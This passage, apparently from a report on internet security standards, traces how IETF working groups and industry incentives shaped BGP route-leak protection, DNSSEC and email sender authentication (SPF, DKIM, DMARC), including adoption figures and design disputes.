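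The result was RFC 9234, which the RFC Editor's *RFC 9234 on Route Leak Prevention and Detection Using Roles in UPDATE* announced on 6 May 2022. Azimov, Bogomazov and colleagues note in *Route Leak Prevention and Detection Using Roles in UPDATE and OPEN Messages* that operators already marked routes by hand to prevent leaks, but nothing checked whether the configuration was right. Under the new rules, two routers declare their roles, such as provider and customer, when they connect, and refuse the connection if the roles are incompatible. The 1989 specification had a similar check.

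The second part of RFC 9234 is a mark on the route. When AS 20 sends "20 10" to its customer the retailer, it adds a mark meaning the route may now go only to customers. If the retailer's router follows RFC 9234, it will not pass the route up to AS 50. An older router may pass the route up, but it normally leaves the mark attached, and AS 50 rejects the marked route because it came from a customer.

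The table shows the effect of the protections on the four announcements that AS 50 might receive. In every column, the hospital has signed an ROA and AS 50 uses origin validation.

| Path AS 50 receives | Origin validation alone | With BGPsec | With ASPA | With RFC 9234 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "66" (false origin) | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| "66 10" (forged link to the hospital) | Accepts | Rejects if it insists on signatures | Rejects if the hospital has listed its providers | Accepts |
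| "66 20 10" (forged link to AS 20) | Accepts | Rejects if it insists on signatures | Rejects if AS 20 has listed its providers | Accepts |
| "70 20 10" (leak) | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects if AS 20 has listed its providers | Rejects if AS 20 marked the route |

RFC 9234 protects against accidents but not attacks, since an attacker who forges a path can leave out the mark. The IETF's *AS_PATH Verification* (2022), an earlier version of the ASPA draft, makes this point about both origin validation and RFC 9234. Sriram considers the limitation acceptable, arguing that if 99% of leaks were accidental, a fix that stopped only those would still be worth having.

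The handling of route leaks is the strongest evidence in the routing record for the structural explanation. Engineers offered text on leaks, but SIDR sent the problem elsewhere, and the published threat model cites the group's charter as one reason for omitting them. RFC 9234 came eleven years after SIDR first discussed leaks, while origin validation, which stayed mostly within SIDR, took under seven years from the group's creation to its RFC in January 2013. Keeping security data outside BGP let SIDR avoid IDR and move quickly, but it may also have kept leaks out of the group's work, because the proposed fixes needed new information inside BGP.

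Bellovin's reply is still persuasive, because designers cannot write a defence against something they cannot distinguish from normal behaviour. A network that really sells transit to both sides produces the same kind of path as one that leaks routes. But the lack of a definition resulted partly from how the work was divided. SIDR wanted a definition before acting, IDR left the definition to GROW, and GROW did not begin serious work on one until about two years after Morrow's message.

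No group's job included all three parts of the work: the definition, the change to BGP and its protection. The groups were in contact, contrary to what a simple reading of Conway would predict. Morrow chaired both SIDR and GROW, several groups shared the same engineers, and they wrote to one another often. Even after RFC 9234, a companion proposal for marking routes, *Methods for Detection and Mitigation of BGP Route Leaks* (Sriram and Azimov, 2024), remained in GROW. It proposed a different kind of mark, which operators could set up with the roles in RFC 9234. In March 2025, Sriram (2025) said the draft had been in "keep alive mode" for several years.

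### How far the protections have spread

Origin validation has spread furthest. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) reports that the RPKI has only recently reached 50% coverage, more than fourteen years after the IETF published its architecture in 2012. Coverage measures what address holders have signed, but a signature protects nobody unless the networks that receive a false route check it against the signature and drop it.

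If half of all blocks have ROAs and, say, half of all networks reject invalid routes, a randomly chosen network will reject a hijack of a randomly chosen block about a quarter of the time. Actual protection differs because a large provider that rejects a false route also protects its customers.

BGPsec has almost no production use on the public internet, nine years after its specification was published. The IETF's *WG Action* rechartering SIDROPS describes the deployment of the RPKI, origin validation and BGPsec together as "still underway". RFC 9234 has open-source implementations, and some internet exchange points, where many networks interconnect, have deployed it.

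The unfinished specification has itself delayed the use of ASPA. In *ASPAs and IETF Updates* (2025), APNIC, the registry for the Asia-Pacific region, said it would build ASPA support from the drafts but wait for the RFCs before releasing it, with completion planned for late 2025. When a registry waits, its members have no easy way to publish their provider lists, so a delay in a standards body can look like non-adoption.

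### Cost, partial benefit and the power of registries

Origin validation and BGPsec make a useful comparison because SIDR wrote both, so the structure was the same, but they placed very different demands on operators. Christian and Tauber had warned in 2008 that most routers lacked hardware for cryptography, and that operators might refuse a solution that required new equipment or made routers unstable. They recommended confining heavy processing to a few machines. Origin validation does this by having separate servers check the signatures, so routers only consult the results. BGPsec has routers sign and check the announcements themselves, and its messages are larger.

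The hospital benefits from its ROA as soon as one distant network starts to check, whatever the networks in between do, but a BGPsec chain works only if every network on the path signs. If each network independently has a one in two chance of signing, a path of four networks is fully signed about 6% of the time. If the chance is one in ten, the path is fully signed 1 time in 10,000. In *BGP Security in Partial Deployment* (2013), Robert Lychev, Sharon Goldberg and Michael Schapira found that, under the routing policies networks were most likely to use, partly deployed path signing added only meagre protection to what origin validation already gave.

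This fits the incentive explanation, which predicts that when a feature has one owner but is burdensome to adopt early, the specification will appear but few will use it. SIDR's five-year wait on RPSEC therefore probably reduced actual protection very little, because operators would have faced the same burden if BGPsec had appeared in 2012. The wait could matter more for ASPA, because its checks take little computation and its basic idea, testing whether a path is plausible, was listed for further study in RPSEC's 2008 draft.

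A third obstacle was operators' concern about control. They told RPSEC that they doubted a system with a single root of trust because it might require them to give up autonomy over their own routing. SIDR's 2008 charter therefore promised to support both hierarchical trust and looser arrangements. In the RPKI as built, the regional registries are at the top of the hierarchy.

Kent and Chi treat registries as a possible threat because staff could misuse certificates under criminal influence or pressure from the country where the registry operates. If a registry withdrew the hospital's certificate, the hospital's block would become unprotected again, but most networks would still accept its routes. If the registry issued a certificate for the block to someone else, that party could sign an ROA naming another network, which would make the hospital's genuine announcements invalid. A registry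 can do this only with the addresses it manages, and Kent and Chi expected network operators to deal with such abuse administratively once they noticed it. An operator that adopts the RPKI therefore gains protection from hijackers but also some exposure to its registry.

*Reviewing a historical Internet vulnerability*, a review of BGP security proposals, attributes slow adoption to cost and a remarkable lack of agreement on what needed securing. The two causes are hard to separate for route leaks. Christian and Tauber observed that most providers disliked revealing in public registries which neighbours paid them, which is the information a leak detector needs. Large providers could also address leaks privately. Sriram describes a common practice of tagging each route on arrival by the kind of neighbour that sent it, so that the provider's own routers do not leak it. A provider that had already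 stopped its own leaks had less reason to pay an engineer to carry a draft through three working groups.

RFC 9234 avoids the privacy problem because two neighbouring networks that already know their commercial relationship declare it only to each other. ASPA requires each network to publish its list of providers, so the number of networks that do so will give some idea of how much reluctance to disclose these relationships matters.

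## Case history: signing the domain name system

Secure routing delivers traffic to the right address, but people start from a name, which the domain name system (DNS) turns into an address. Since the 1990s the IETF has been developing DNSSEC (Domain Name System Security Extensions), which adds digital signatures to DNS answers. One IETF group at a time wrote the core of DNSSEC, whereas five groups shared the work on routing security. But DNSSEC protects a name only with help from companies that no IETF group governs, so the gaps in this case lie mostly between the IETF and outsiders.

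### How a forged answer works

Suppose the hospital's website is www.example.com. A patient's laptop sends that name to a resolver, a server that looks up names for many users and often belongs to their internet provider. The resolver queries a root server, which refers it to the servers for .com. Those refer it to the servers for example.com, which return the address. The resolver keeps the answer in a cache for a set time so it can reply to the next patient immediately.

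Ordinary DNS accepts "almost anything from almost anybody", as Woolf puts it in *DNSSEC Goes Mainstream*. A resolver takes the first reply that matches the query number and port number of its request. There are 65,536 possible query numbers, so if the resolver always uses the same port and 100 forged replies arrive before the real one, the attack has about a 0.15% chance of success. If it fails, the attacker has to wait, because the resolver has cached the true answer.

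In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way to avoid the wait. The attacker makes the resolver look up invented names, such as x1.example.com and x2.example.com, which are never in the cache. Each forged reply also carries a false address for example.com's servers. At 100 forged replies per name, about 450 invented names give an even chance of capturing the whole domain. Software makers responded by varying the port number too, which can multiply the guesses needed by tens of thousands. Varying the port does not stop an attacker who can read the query in transit and copy its numbers, as Roy Arends points out in CircleID's *The Excruciating Slow Rise of DNSSEC*. Arends is a DNS engineer at the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates the domain name system.

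### The chain for one name

The DNS consists of zones, such as the root, .com and example.com, each run by one organisation. Under DNSSEC each zone signs its records with a private key and publishes the matching public key. To show that the public key is genuine, the parent zone publishes a signed fingerprint of it, called a delegation signer (DS) record. The root has no parent, so every resolver that checks signatures needs a copy of the root's key in advance.

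Most zones use two keys. The key-signing key signs only the zone's list of keys, and the zone-signing key signs everything else. The parent's fingerprint refers to the key-signing key, so a zone can replace its zone-signing key without involving the parent. Edward Lewis, a member of the original design team, explains in *Where Did DNSSEC Go Wrong?* (2024) that designers added the second key after workshops showed that parents could be slow to respond.

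To check the hospital's address, the resolver works down the chain.

| Record | Zone that publishes it | Key that signs it |
|---|---|---|
| The root's list of keys | Root | Root's key-signing key, which the resolver already has |
| Fingerprint of .com's key | Root | Root's zone-signing key |
| .com's list of keys | .com | .com's key-signing key, which must match the fingerprint |
| Fingerprint of example.com's key | .com | .com's zone-signing key |
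| example.com's list of keys | example.com | example.com's key-signing key, which must match the fingerprint |
| Address of www.example.com | example.com | example.com's zone-signing key |

If a signature or fingerprint is wrong, the resolver returns an error instead of an address. If .com proves that it holds no fingerprint for example.com, the resolver treats the domain as unsigned and accepts any answer. Even if the hospital signs every record it has, the signatures therefore protect nobody unless .com holds the domain's fingerprint.

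The company that hosts the hospital's DNS records creates the keys, and the hospital typically copies the fingerprint into a form on the website of its registrar, the company that sold it the name. The registrar sends the fingerprint to the registry, the company that runs .com, which adds it to the .com zone. The IETF wrote the protocol for this transfer, but no IETF group governs whether a registrar offers the form or checks what customers enter. ICANN sets terms for registrars and registries in .com and other generic domains, while the registries for country domains such as Sweden's .se mostly set their own.

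Mistakes on this route harm the adopter. If the hospital moves to a new hosting company and nobody updates the fingerprint, resolvers that check signatures will not return the site's true address. Patients whose resolvers ignore signatures will be unaffected.

### Twenty years to a signed root

Steven Bellovin, then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, described attacks on the DNS in a 1990 paper, which he shared with CERT, a computer emergency centre. Digital signatures were a fairly obvious remedy, according to the Internet Society's *DNSSEC History Project*, but nobody pursued them because of the processing they required, packet sizes, a patent on the RSA signature method, export controls on cryptography and the difficulty of changing the DNS. Bellovin withheld the paper until 1995, when he found a copy on a convicted hacker's public file server and published it as *Using the Domain Name System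 for System Break-ins*.

The IETF had begun drafting by February 1994 and published the first specification, RFC 2065, in January 1997. RFC 2535 replaced it in 1999. The leading DNS server software soon supported the new version, but deployment stalled. According to the Internet Society's *Timeline*, experiments in 2001 showed that the way RFC 2535 handled keys would make deployment difficult, if not impossible.

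The early design caused trouble because it stored the parent's signatures with the child. In the exchange that Gieben's *Chain of Trust* describes, the child sent its key to the parent, which signed it and sent the signature back for the child to publish. Whenever a parent replaced its own key, every signature it had made for its children became useless. A parent with ten million signed children would have had to send out ten million new signatures, and if 1% of the children had failed to install theirs in time, 100,000 domains would have stopped working for anyone who checked the signatures.

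The DS record removed this problem. The parent publishes and signs the fingerprint itself, so when it replaces a key it re-signs its own records and its children don't have to do anything. The change required rewriting the specification, which the IETF published as RFCs 4033, 4034 and 4035 in March 2005. Sweden signed .se that October. The root stayed unsigned until July 2010, and until then resolver operators had to obtain keys for signed zones by other means. *Overcoming DNSSEC Islands of Security* (2025) describes one of these, a central lookaside registry for zones whose parents had not signed. Repeated redesign tired even supporters. In 2008 the DNS developer Paul Vixie called DNSSEC "a colossal flop, but not a mistake", and urged people to deploy it anyway.

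Lewis traces the weak link between parent and child to the original DNS documents, which refer to a "zone administrator". In his account, the term encouraged designers to treat each zone as self-contained and responsible for its own security, in keeping with the operators' motto "my network, my rules". This resembles Conway's argument, except that the design copied how operators ran their networks rather than how the IETF divided its work. The designers also expected signing to begin with individual domains and spread upwards, with the root perhaps last. Instead, the root and top-level domains signed first. By some estimates, over 90% of top-level domains and other infrastructure zones have signed, compared with fewer than 10% of the domains below them.

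Operators entered the process late. Lewis says that workshops for people who ran DNS servers began after initial development and continued for five years. Many attendees were also programmers who could work around a difficult design, and their ease with it made the designers overconfident. But the division of work only partly explains the operators' late entry. Some of the specialists whose needs the architecture missed did not yet exist when the IETF drew it up, because there was no significant commercial hosting of domains.

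### Signed denials and the list of names

A resolver also needs proof that a name does not exist, or an attacker could make the hospital's domain appear not to exist by forging a "no such name" reply. The designers assumed that computers connected to the internet were too insecure to hold private keys. Zone operators therefore had to sign all their answers in advance on offline machines, and they could not sign a separate denial for every name someone might invent.

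DNSSEC solved this by sorting the names in a zone and signing the gaps between them. In an example from Cisco's *Internet Protocol Journal*, a resolver asks for b.nl and receives a signed NSEC record showing that the name after a.nl is d.nl. This proves that b.nl does not exist, but it also reveals d.nl. Anyone can then ask for a name just after d.nl to learn the next one, and so on around the zone. Listing every name in a zone of a million takes about a million queries.

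In RFC 4033 the IETF acknowledged that an attacker could list the contents of a signed zone, but did not regard that as an attack on the DNS itself. Some registries considered it unacceptable because a stranger could use the list of names to look up their customers' contact details in bulk, and some registries had legal duties to protect those details.

The repair, NSEC3, became RFC 5155 in March 2008. *Authenticated Denial in DNS* (Gieben and Mekking, 2014) lists three earlier proposals as background. NSEC3 sorts and links scrambled versions of the names, called hashes, so a reply reveals two hashes instead of names. An attacker can still collect the hashes, hash likely names such as "mail" or "payroll", and look for matches. NSEC3 also lets large zones leave out denial records for unsigned child zones, which greatly reduced the resources needed to sign .com. *DNSSEC deployment* (miek.nl,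 2009), by an engineer who had worked on the protocol, gives the growing number of denial record types as one reason for his doubts about DNSSEC.

A newer method, compact denial, avoids the lists. *Compact Denial of Existence in DNSSEC* (Huque, 2025) describes how the server signs each denial when the query arrives, so it doesn't have to reveal a neighbouring name. This requires keeping a private key online, which the designers of the 1990s had ruled out.

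Neither Lewis nor the Internet Society's timeline describes a chair ruling privacy or operational concerns out of scope, whereas the SIDR group's charter excluded route leaks. Privacy objections gained force when registries prepared to sign real zones and had to deal with the consequences. The IETF standardised a remedy within about three years of the 2005 documents, and engineers from the British registry and from Verisign, which runs .com, helped to write it. This looks more like people taking part once they had something to lose than like a gap between charters.

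### Why browsers did not adopt DANE

A signed DNS could carry other information that needs protection. When a browser connects to a website over TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, the site presents a certificate in which a company called a certificate authority vouches for the site's key. Any authority that the browser trusts can vouch for any name, so one corrupt or careless authority endangers every site.

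In August 2012 the IETF published DANE (DNS-based Authentication of Named Entities) as RFC 6698. DANE lets a site put its key, or a fingerprint of its certificate, in its signed DNS records. The hospital could publish its own key, and a browser could check it through the chain from the root without relying on any certificate authority. The hospital could also keep its certificate and use DANE to tell browsers to accept no other.

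Most devices leave the checking of signatures to a resolver, so the stretch between the device and the resolver is unprotected, as *A Survey and Evaluation Framework for Secure DNS Resolution* (2025) explains. A browser that relied on DANE would therefore have to fetch and check the whole chain of signatures itself, which adds delay. RFC 9102, published in August 2021, lets the website send the chain along with its certificate, so the browser doesn't have to fetch it. But an attacker with a false certificate could leave the chain out, and the browser could not tell the fake site from the millions of real sites that never send one. The IETF's TLS group worked on the idea without reaching agreement, and the RFC was published as an independent submission, without the IETF's endorsement.

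In his APNIC Blog essay *Calling time on DNSSEC?* (2024), APNIC chief scientist Geoff Huston blames timing for DANE's failure to displace certificate authorities. He thinks it might have succeeded if it had appeared in the mid-1990s, but that by 2021 the authorities were so entrenched that browser makers and websites found the cost of moving too high. Hoffman's *Realities in DNSSEC Deployment* blames DNSSEC itself, since protocols that depend on it languished when it did.

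DANE needed a specification from the IETF, code from browser makers, signatures from website owners and at least acceptance from certificate authorities, whose business it threatened. This fits the structural explanation, in which a feature's parts are scattered among organisations. The incentives were also poor, because with few domains signed, a browser that supported DANE would still have had to trust every certificate authority for the rest of the web, and its users would have gained little. DANE has been used more between mail servers, whose operators had no well-functioning certificate system to fall back on.

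Researchers still propose new uses for signed records. *IRTF at IETF-127 in San Francisco* (Kutscher, 2026) describes a prize-winning paper in which Protick Bhowmick and colleagues propose that certificate authorities use these records to publish lists of cancelled certificates. In their evaluation, resolvers could answer 99.8% of checks without contacting the authority.

### Why more people check signatures than sign

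The usual summary of DNSSEC adoption in 2025, given in the APNIC Blog's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026), is about 36% validation and 7% secure delegation. Validation is the share of users whose resolvers check signatures, and secure delegation is the share of domains that have signed their records and placed a fingerprint with the parent. Huston (2025) stresses in *Some DNSSEC Measurements* that his validation figure counts users, not signed names.

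Validation and signing rates differ because different people decide on each. An internet provider can turn on validation for all its customers at once, and they don't need to know about it. Validation has reached nearly 98% in Ghana and 53% across Africa, according to CircleID's *DNSSEC Validation Climbs Across Africa Ahead of Root Key Rollover*. Each domain must be signed separately, and the fingerprint must then pass through the registrar. Even among the 1,000 most popular domains, only 18% had secure delegation when Jantzen and Thomassen (2025) presented *Towards an Industry Best Practice for DS Automation*. Both work for deSEC, a non-profit that hosts signed domains and promotes automation.

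A lookup benefits from DNSSEC only when the domain name is signed and the resolver checks the signature. Huston estimated in 2024 that 3.2% of queries to one large public resolver were for signed names, and that about a third of users had resolvers that checked signatures. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate that 1% of lookups benefit.

Some domain holders sign their domains but never complete the chain of trust, which requires a fingerprint of their key in the parent zone. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of DNSSEC's specifications, includes a scan of 3.9 million popular domains that found signing keys in 268,061 but fingerprints at the parent for only 203,395. Signing therefore gave users no protection in roughly a quarter of the signed domains. The fraction is approximate because the study's totals are slightly inconsistent.

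### Registrars then and now

For *Understanding the Role of Registrars in DNSSEC Deployment* (2017), Taejoong Chung and colleagues bought domains from leading registrars and tried to turn on DNSSEC. Many registrars did not support it or made customers take cumbersome steps, and some accepted fingerprints in ways that left room for errors or forgery. When a separate company such as Cloudflare hosted the DNS records, about 40% of domain owners did not complete the setup. At the time, only about 1% of domains in .com, .net and .org had a working chain.

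Since then, engineers have found a way to avoid the form. The hosting company publishes the fingerprint it wants in the domain's own zone, signed with the current key, and the registry or registrar collects it, checks the signature and updates the parent. The first fingerprint is harder to verify because the parent has no earlier key to check it against, so the hosting company vouches for the new key through a domain of its own that already has a complete chain. Several country registries now do some or all of this, including those of Sweden, Switzerland and the Czech Republic.

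Generic domains, including .com with its 159.4 million names (42% of all domains), have lagged behind. They cannot use the automation without ICANN's approval. ICANN's security committee, the SSAC, had asked for clearer operating rules because country registries handled the details differently. The IETF's DNS operations group wrote them, and they became RFC 10026 in 2026. That document, Sheng and Thomassen's *Operational Recommendations for DNSSEC Delegation Signer (DS) Automation*, recommends that a registry refuse any update that would break the chain. For a few days after any change, the registry should also tell resolvers to keep the fingerprint for only 5 to 15 minutes, so that a mistake does not last long. In August 2026 the SSAC's *DNSSEC Delegation Signer Record Automation* recommended making automation an industry best practice.

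This delay supports the structural explanation better than anything in DNSSEC's design history. The IETF published the basic method in 2014, it works in country domains, and some generic registries have said they want it. Those registries were waiting for approval from one organisation, which was waiting for guidelines from another. Incentives still matter. Jantzen and Thomassen report secure delegation rates of 50% to 70% in some places under the same IETF specifications, and Lewis notes that some registries offer financial incentives for signing.

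### Replacing the root's key

Every validating resolver depends on the root's key-signing key, so replacing it is the riskiest routine operation in DNSSEC. After the change, a resolver without the new key would reject signed answers for all its users. ICANN planned the first replacement for 2017 but postponed it to 2018 because its measurements of resolvers' readiness were unclear. According to a timeline that ICANN's Arends presented at nog.fi, a meeting of Finnish network operators, the pandemic then disrupted plans for a second replacement. ICANN generated another key in 2023 but abandoned it because the hardware holding it was nearing the end of its life.

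The current key, KSK-2024, appeared in the root zone on 11 January 2025 and began signing on 11 October 2026, which gave resolvers 21 months to pick it up automatically. ICANN's *Root Zone KSK Rollover* reports no signs of widespread disruption. Japan's domain registry, JPRS, adds in *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) that ICANN was assessing reports of some affected systems and would revoke the old key on 11 January 2027. ICANN has also consulted on changing the root key's signature algorithm. These changes have been slow, but one organisation runs the schedule and warns resolver operators well in advance, which nobody does when a hospital changes hosting company.

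### Whether DNSSEC is worth deploying

Huston argues against DNSSEC because many of those who bear its costs do so for someone else's benefit. A website that uses TLS bears the cost of a certificate and benefits directly, because browsers can verify that they have reached the right site. If a forged DNS answer sends a patient to an impostor's site, the impostor has no valid certificate and the browser shows a warning. With DNSSEC, the operators of parent zones and resolvers bear costs for other people's security. The browser usually cannot tell whether anyone checked the signatures, so it must still verify the site itself. Google, Amazon and Microsoft are among the companies that leave some of the most heavily used names unsigned.

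The IANIX website, also critical of DNSSEC, keeps a long list of outages linked to it. The security researcher Thomas Ptáček raised another objection in "Against DNSSEC" (2015), among others: governments control top-level domains and would gain power over website identities if browsers relied on DANE.

Arends replied in the CircleID dialogue that the list seldom explains why an outage happened and leaves out the many DNS failures unrelated to signatures. The second article in that series, *Common Beliefs About DNSSEC Put to the Test* (2026), drew endorsements from more than 60 people in the industry and argues that both critiques describe an older DNSSEC. Lewis concedes that the economics are unfavourable. He disagrees with colleagues who think better promotion would help, and treats low adoption as a criticism of the design, since many operators who understand DNSSEC have reasons for declining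 it.

The best reply to Huston is that his argument depends on certificates, and authorities often decide whether to issue one by looking for a token in the applicant's DNS records. An attacker who forges the DNS answer can obtain a genuine certificate for the hospital's name, and browsers will then accept the fake site without a warning. Huston himself lists this as a weakness of the certificate system. Arends points to ballots in the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on their rules. The ballots aim to require authorities to check DNSSEC signatures, which would protect a signed domain even for users whose resolvers never check them. The hospital would still have to sign its zone and get the fingerprint into .com.

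## Case history: proving who sent an email

Mail servers also use the domain name system to look up who may send mail for a domain. Unlike DNSSEC, these checks are now widely used. They need a further set of rules to work together as one protection, and an industry group wrote those rules in 2012, before the IETF did. The rules break mailing lists, and IETF groups have been trying to fix this since 2014.

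### Why a sender can claim any address

Servers exchange mail using SMTP, the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol, which dates from 1982. The sending server gives a return address for error notices, then the recipient's address, then the message. Readers see the From line in the message itself, which need not match the return address, just as the letterhead on a paper letter need not match the envelope.

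SMTP does not verify the return address or the From address. Suppose a scammer wants Bob, a patient, to pay a false hospital bill. The scammer's server connects to Bob's mail server, gives any return address, and delivers a message with billing@example.com, an address at the hospital's domain, in the From line. SMTP gives Bob's server no way to distinguish this message from a real bill.

Bob's server cannot refuse all mail from machines unconnected with the address in the From line, because much of that mail is legitimate. Newsletter companies send on behalf of clients, universities forward mail to their graduates, and mailing lists send each member's message to all the others.

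### Three checks and one mailing list

SPF (Sender Policy Framework) checks the machine that sends the message. The hospital publishes a DNS record listing the servers that may use its domain in the return address, and Bob's server checks whether the connecting machine is on that list.

DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) checks the message itself. The hospital's server signs the text and some of the header lines, such as From and Subject, with a private key. Bob's server fetches the matching public key from the DNS and checks the signature, which fails if anyone has changed the signed text on the way.

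A scammer can pass both checks by using their own domain, because neither check requires that domain to match the one in the From line. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) requires at least one of the checks to pass for the domain in the From line or, by default, for a related domain, such as mail.example.com when the From line shows example.com. The domain's owner also publishes a policy asking receivers to treat messages that fail as usual ("none"), regard them as suspicious ("quarantine"), or refuse them ("reject"). Receivers can send the owner reports on messages that use the domain.

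Now suppose Ana, a doctor at the hospital, writes from ana@example.com to a mailing list for heart specialists, cardio@lists.example.org. The list adds "[cardio]" to the subject and a footer with unsubscribe instructions. It sends the message to its members, including Bob's cousin Carol, using its own return address so that error notices go to the list.

Carol's server finds that the list's machine may send for lists.example.org, so SPF passes for that domain rather than for example.com. Ana's DKIM signature fails because the list changed the subject and the text. Neither check passes for example.com, so DMARC fails, and if the hospital's policy is "reject", Carol's server refuses a genuine message.

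| How the message travels | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly from the hospital | Passes for example.com | Passes for example.com | Passes |
| From the swindler, with the hospital in the From line | Passes for the swindler's domain | Passes for the swindler's domain | Fails |
| Forwarded unchanged by a university | Fails | Passes for example.com | Passes |
| Through the list, with a new subject and footer | Passes for lists.example.org | Fails for example.com | Fails |
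| Through the list, with the list's own address in the From line | Passes for lists.example.org | Fails for example.com | Passes for lists.example.org |

DMARC cannot distinguish a mailing list that forwards a hospital's email from a swindler who impersonates the hospital. *Reclassifying ARC as Historic* (Adams and Levine, 2026) calls this a structural gap. The hospital does not control the servers that forward its email and cannot list them all in its SPF record.

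### A single group fails

In 2004 the IETF formed a group called MARID (MTA Authorization Records in DNS, where an MTA is a mail server) to choose one way for a domain to declare its mail servers. The group had until that August to submit a standard.

The members disagreed about which address to check. SPF checked the return address, which a server can test before it accepts the message but most readers never see. Microsoft's proposal, Sender ID, checked a "purported responsible address" that a formula picked from the message's headers. The formula usually picked the From address, but if the message had a Sender line, it picked the address there instead. A scammer could therefore pass the check by putting his own address in the Sender line and leaving the hospital's in the From line.

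Microsoft had also applied for patents. The IETF's *History for IPR disclosure* (2004) records that in August 2004 the company offered a licence without fees or royalties. Anyone using Sender ID would still have had to sign it. Internet News' *Sender ID Still Making Tracks* reports that critics thought its limits on sublicensing and transfer conflicted with the GPL, a common open-source licence. Open-source projects depend on letting anyone who receives their software pass it on.

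On 2 September, the Apache Software Foundation announced in *DEPLOY* (2004) that its projects, including the widely used spam filter SpamAssassin, could not deploy Sender ID. The Debian Project, which publishes a free operating system, also refused to deploy it. Revised Sender ID drafts allowed a second scheme alongside Microsoft's, but on 22 September the IESG announced that MARID had closed. The US Federal Trade Commission and the standards agency NIST had planned a summit on email authentication for November, according to Cover Pages (2004).

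The closing notice gives two causes. Participants had "fundamental disagreements" from the outset about the record and how receivers should check it, and neither argument nor the available data changed their minds. Having to weigh patents and licences then made the engineering choice harder. Contemporary accounts agree that both causes mattered. CircleID's *MARID is Dead* describes technical disputes dating back to an earlier research group on spam, and says the patents distracted people from them. Internet News' *IETF Shutters E-Mail Working Group* notes that some opponents of Sender ID had purely technical objections.

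The structural explanation fits this case poorly, since one group was responsible for both the record and the check and still failed within months. One participant complained that the group's leaders had tried to create a standard instead of describing what mail operators were already doing.

The proposals went ahead as individual submissions. In a comment on *Sender ID Back from the Dead* (Shafranovich, 2004), a reader signed Wayne accused the IETF's leaders of closing the group to get around its final review. In April 2006 the IETF published both SPF and Sender ID as experiments. In a note at the front, the IESG warned that the two might conflict and that efforts to reconcile them had failed.

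The conflict arose because Sender ID could reuse records that domain owners had written for SPF. Suppose a newsletter company sends the hospital's bulletin with the company's return address and the hospital's address in the From line. The bulletin passes SPF, which checks the company's record, but fails Sender ID, which checks the hospital's record and finds no mention of the company's servers. The IESG warned that valid mail could be lost and asked the community to watch both experiments for two years. The IETF took six years to conclude that few domains had published records for Sender ID, and SPF moved to the standards track in 2014.

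### DKIM's narrow charter and its failed add-on

DKIM began as two rival designs, Yahoo's DomainKeys and Cisco's Identified Internet Mail. The companies merged them in 2005, and the IETF chartered a working group in early 2006. Yahoo had patents too, but it offered a licence that open-source projects could accept.

The charter excluded reputation systems and strong claims about who the sender was, and it required the group to avoid unnecessary changes to systems that companies had already installed. The group published its first standard in May 2007, less than a year and a half after starting work. The narrow scope probably helped, because members did not have to settle the question that had divided MARID. But a DKIM signature on its own shows only that some domain handled the message.

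The same group then wrote ADSP (Author Domain Signing Practices), published in 2009, to connect signatures to the From line. A domain could declare that it signed all its mail and that receivers should discard anything without a valid signature. Since mailing lists broke signatures, the declaration was safe only for domains whose users never posted to lists. Almost no one used ADSP, and in November 2013 the IESG moved to reclassify it as Historic, the IETF's label for specifications it no longer recommends.

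Hector Santos (2013), a software developer, objected on the IETF's mailing list that DMARC "has the same basic issue that ADSP did", though its supporters were promoting it as the better choice. He expected DMARC to do better only because the main companies behind DKIM supported it. A month earlier, he had called the developers of mailing-list software the main barrier to any such policy.

He was right that DMARC and ADSP share a flaw. DMARC improved on ADSP by accepting a pass from SPF as well as DKIM, and by giving domain owners reports that showed which of their servers were failing. But neither improvement solves the problem with Ana's message to the list.

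### An industry group writes DMARC

DMARC grew out of private arrangements. Yahoo, and later Google, had agreed with PayPal, a frequent target of forgers, to block mail that appeared to come from PayPal but lacked its signature. PayPal had to negotiate each arrangement separately. In January 2012 a group that included PayPal, Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and AOL announced a public version, in which a company publishes its policy once and any receiver can apply it.

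The group's members had good reasons to use their own design. A payment company benefited from each large provider that enforced the company's policy, and the providers had less fraud to clean up. Payment notices do not pass through mailing lists, so the payment companies could ignore lists at first. A year after the announcement, the group reported that DMARC covered about 60% of the world's consumer mailboxes.

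DMARC's backers discussed an IETF working group in 2013, but the IETF did not take over the main specification. It was published in 2015 as RFC 7489, an informational document, through a channel for independent submissions, so it did not represent IETF consensus. It was nevertheless widely adopted, as EmailKarma's *Preparing Your DMARC Records for DMARCbis* recounts. RFC 7489 acknowledged that mailing lists often cause DMARC checks to fail, but offered no solution.

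### Yahoo turns on a strict policy

In April 2014 Yahoo changed the policy for yahoo.com, the domain of its ordinary users, to "reject". Attackers had obtained users' address books and were sending mail to the users' friends in the users' names. AOL made the same change later that month. Until then, strict policies had mostly protected companies' automated mail, but Yahoo's users wrote to mailing lists of all kinds.

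Messages from Yahoo users to mailing lists began to bounce, which also affected many people who had never used Yahoo. If a list has 1,000 members, 400 of them at providers that enforce DMARC, and a Yahoo user posts once a day, each post produces 400 bounces, which the list software treats as failed mailboxes. Mailman, a common list program, by default suspends delivery to a member after five days of bounces. All 400 could then stop receiving the list because of another member's address. The policy also disrupted the IETF's own working groups, which conduct their business on mailing lists.

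List operators adapted by putting the list's address in the From line, so that Ana's message arrives from "Ana via cardio". The message then passes DMARC for the list's domain. But a reader who replies may reach the whole list by mistake, and address books and filters no longer match Ana's address. Readers also get used to trusting the name in front of an unfamiliar address, a habit that scammers exploit. The IETF's lists encode the author's address inside one of the IETF's own, as in ana=40example.com@dmarc.ietf.org.

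Yahoo apologised for the disruption but kept the policy. It got most of the benefit, a fall in forged mail, while list operators, many of them volunteers, had to install new software and deal with unhappy members. Yahoo could act quickly because the burden fell on others, which reverses the usual incentive problem.

### ARC and the problem of trust

The IETF chartered a DMARC working group in August 2014 and put forwarded mail and mailing lists first on its agenda. The group's report on the problem appeared two years later. Its main attempt at a fix was ARC (Authenticated Received Chain), which DMARC's backers announced in October 2015 and the working group adopted in June 2016.

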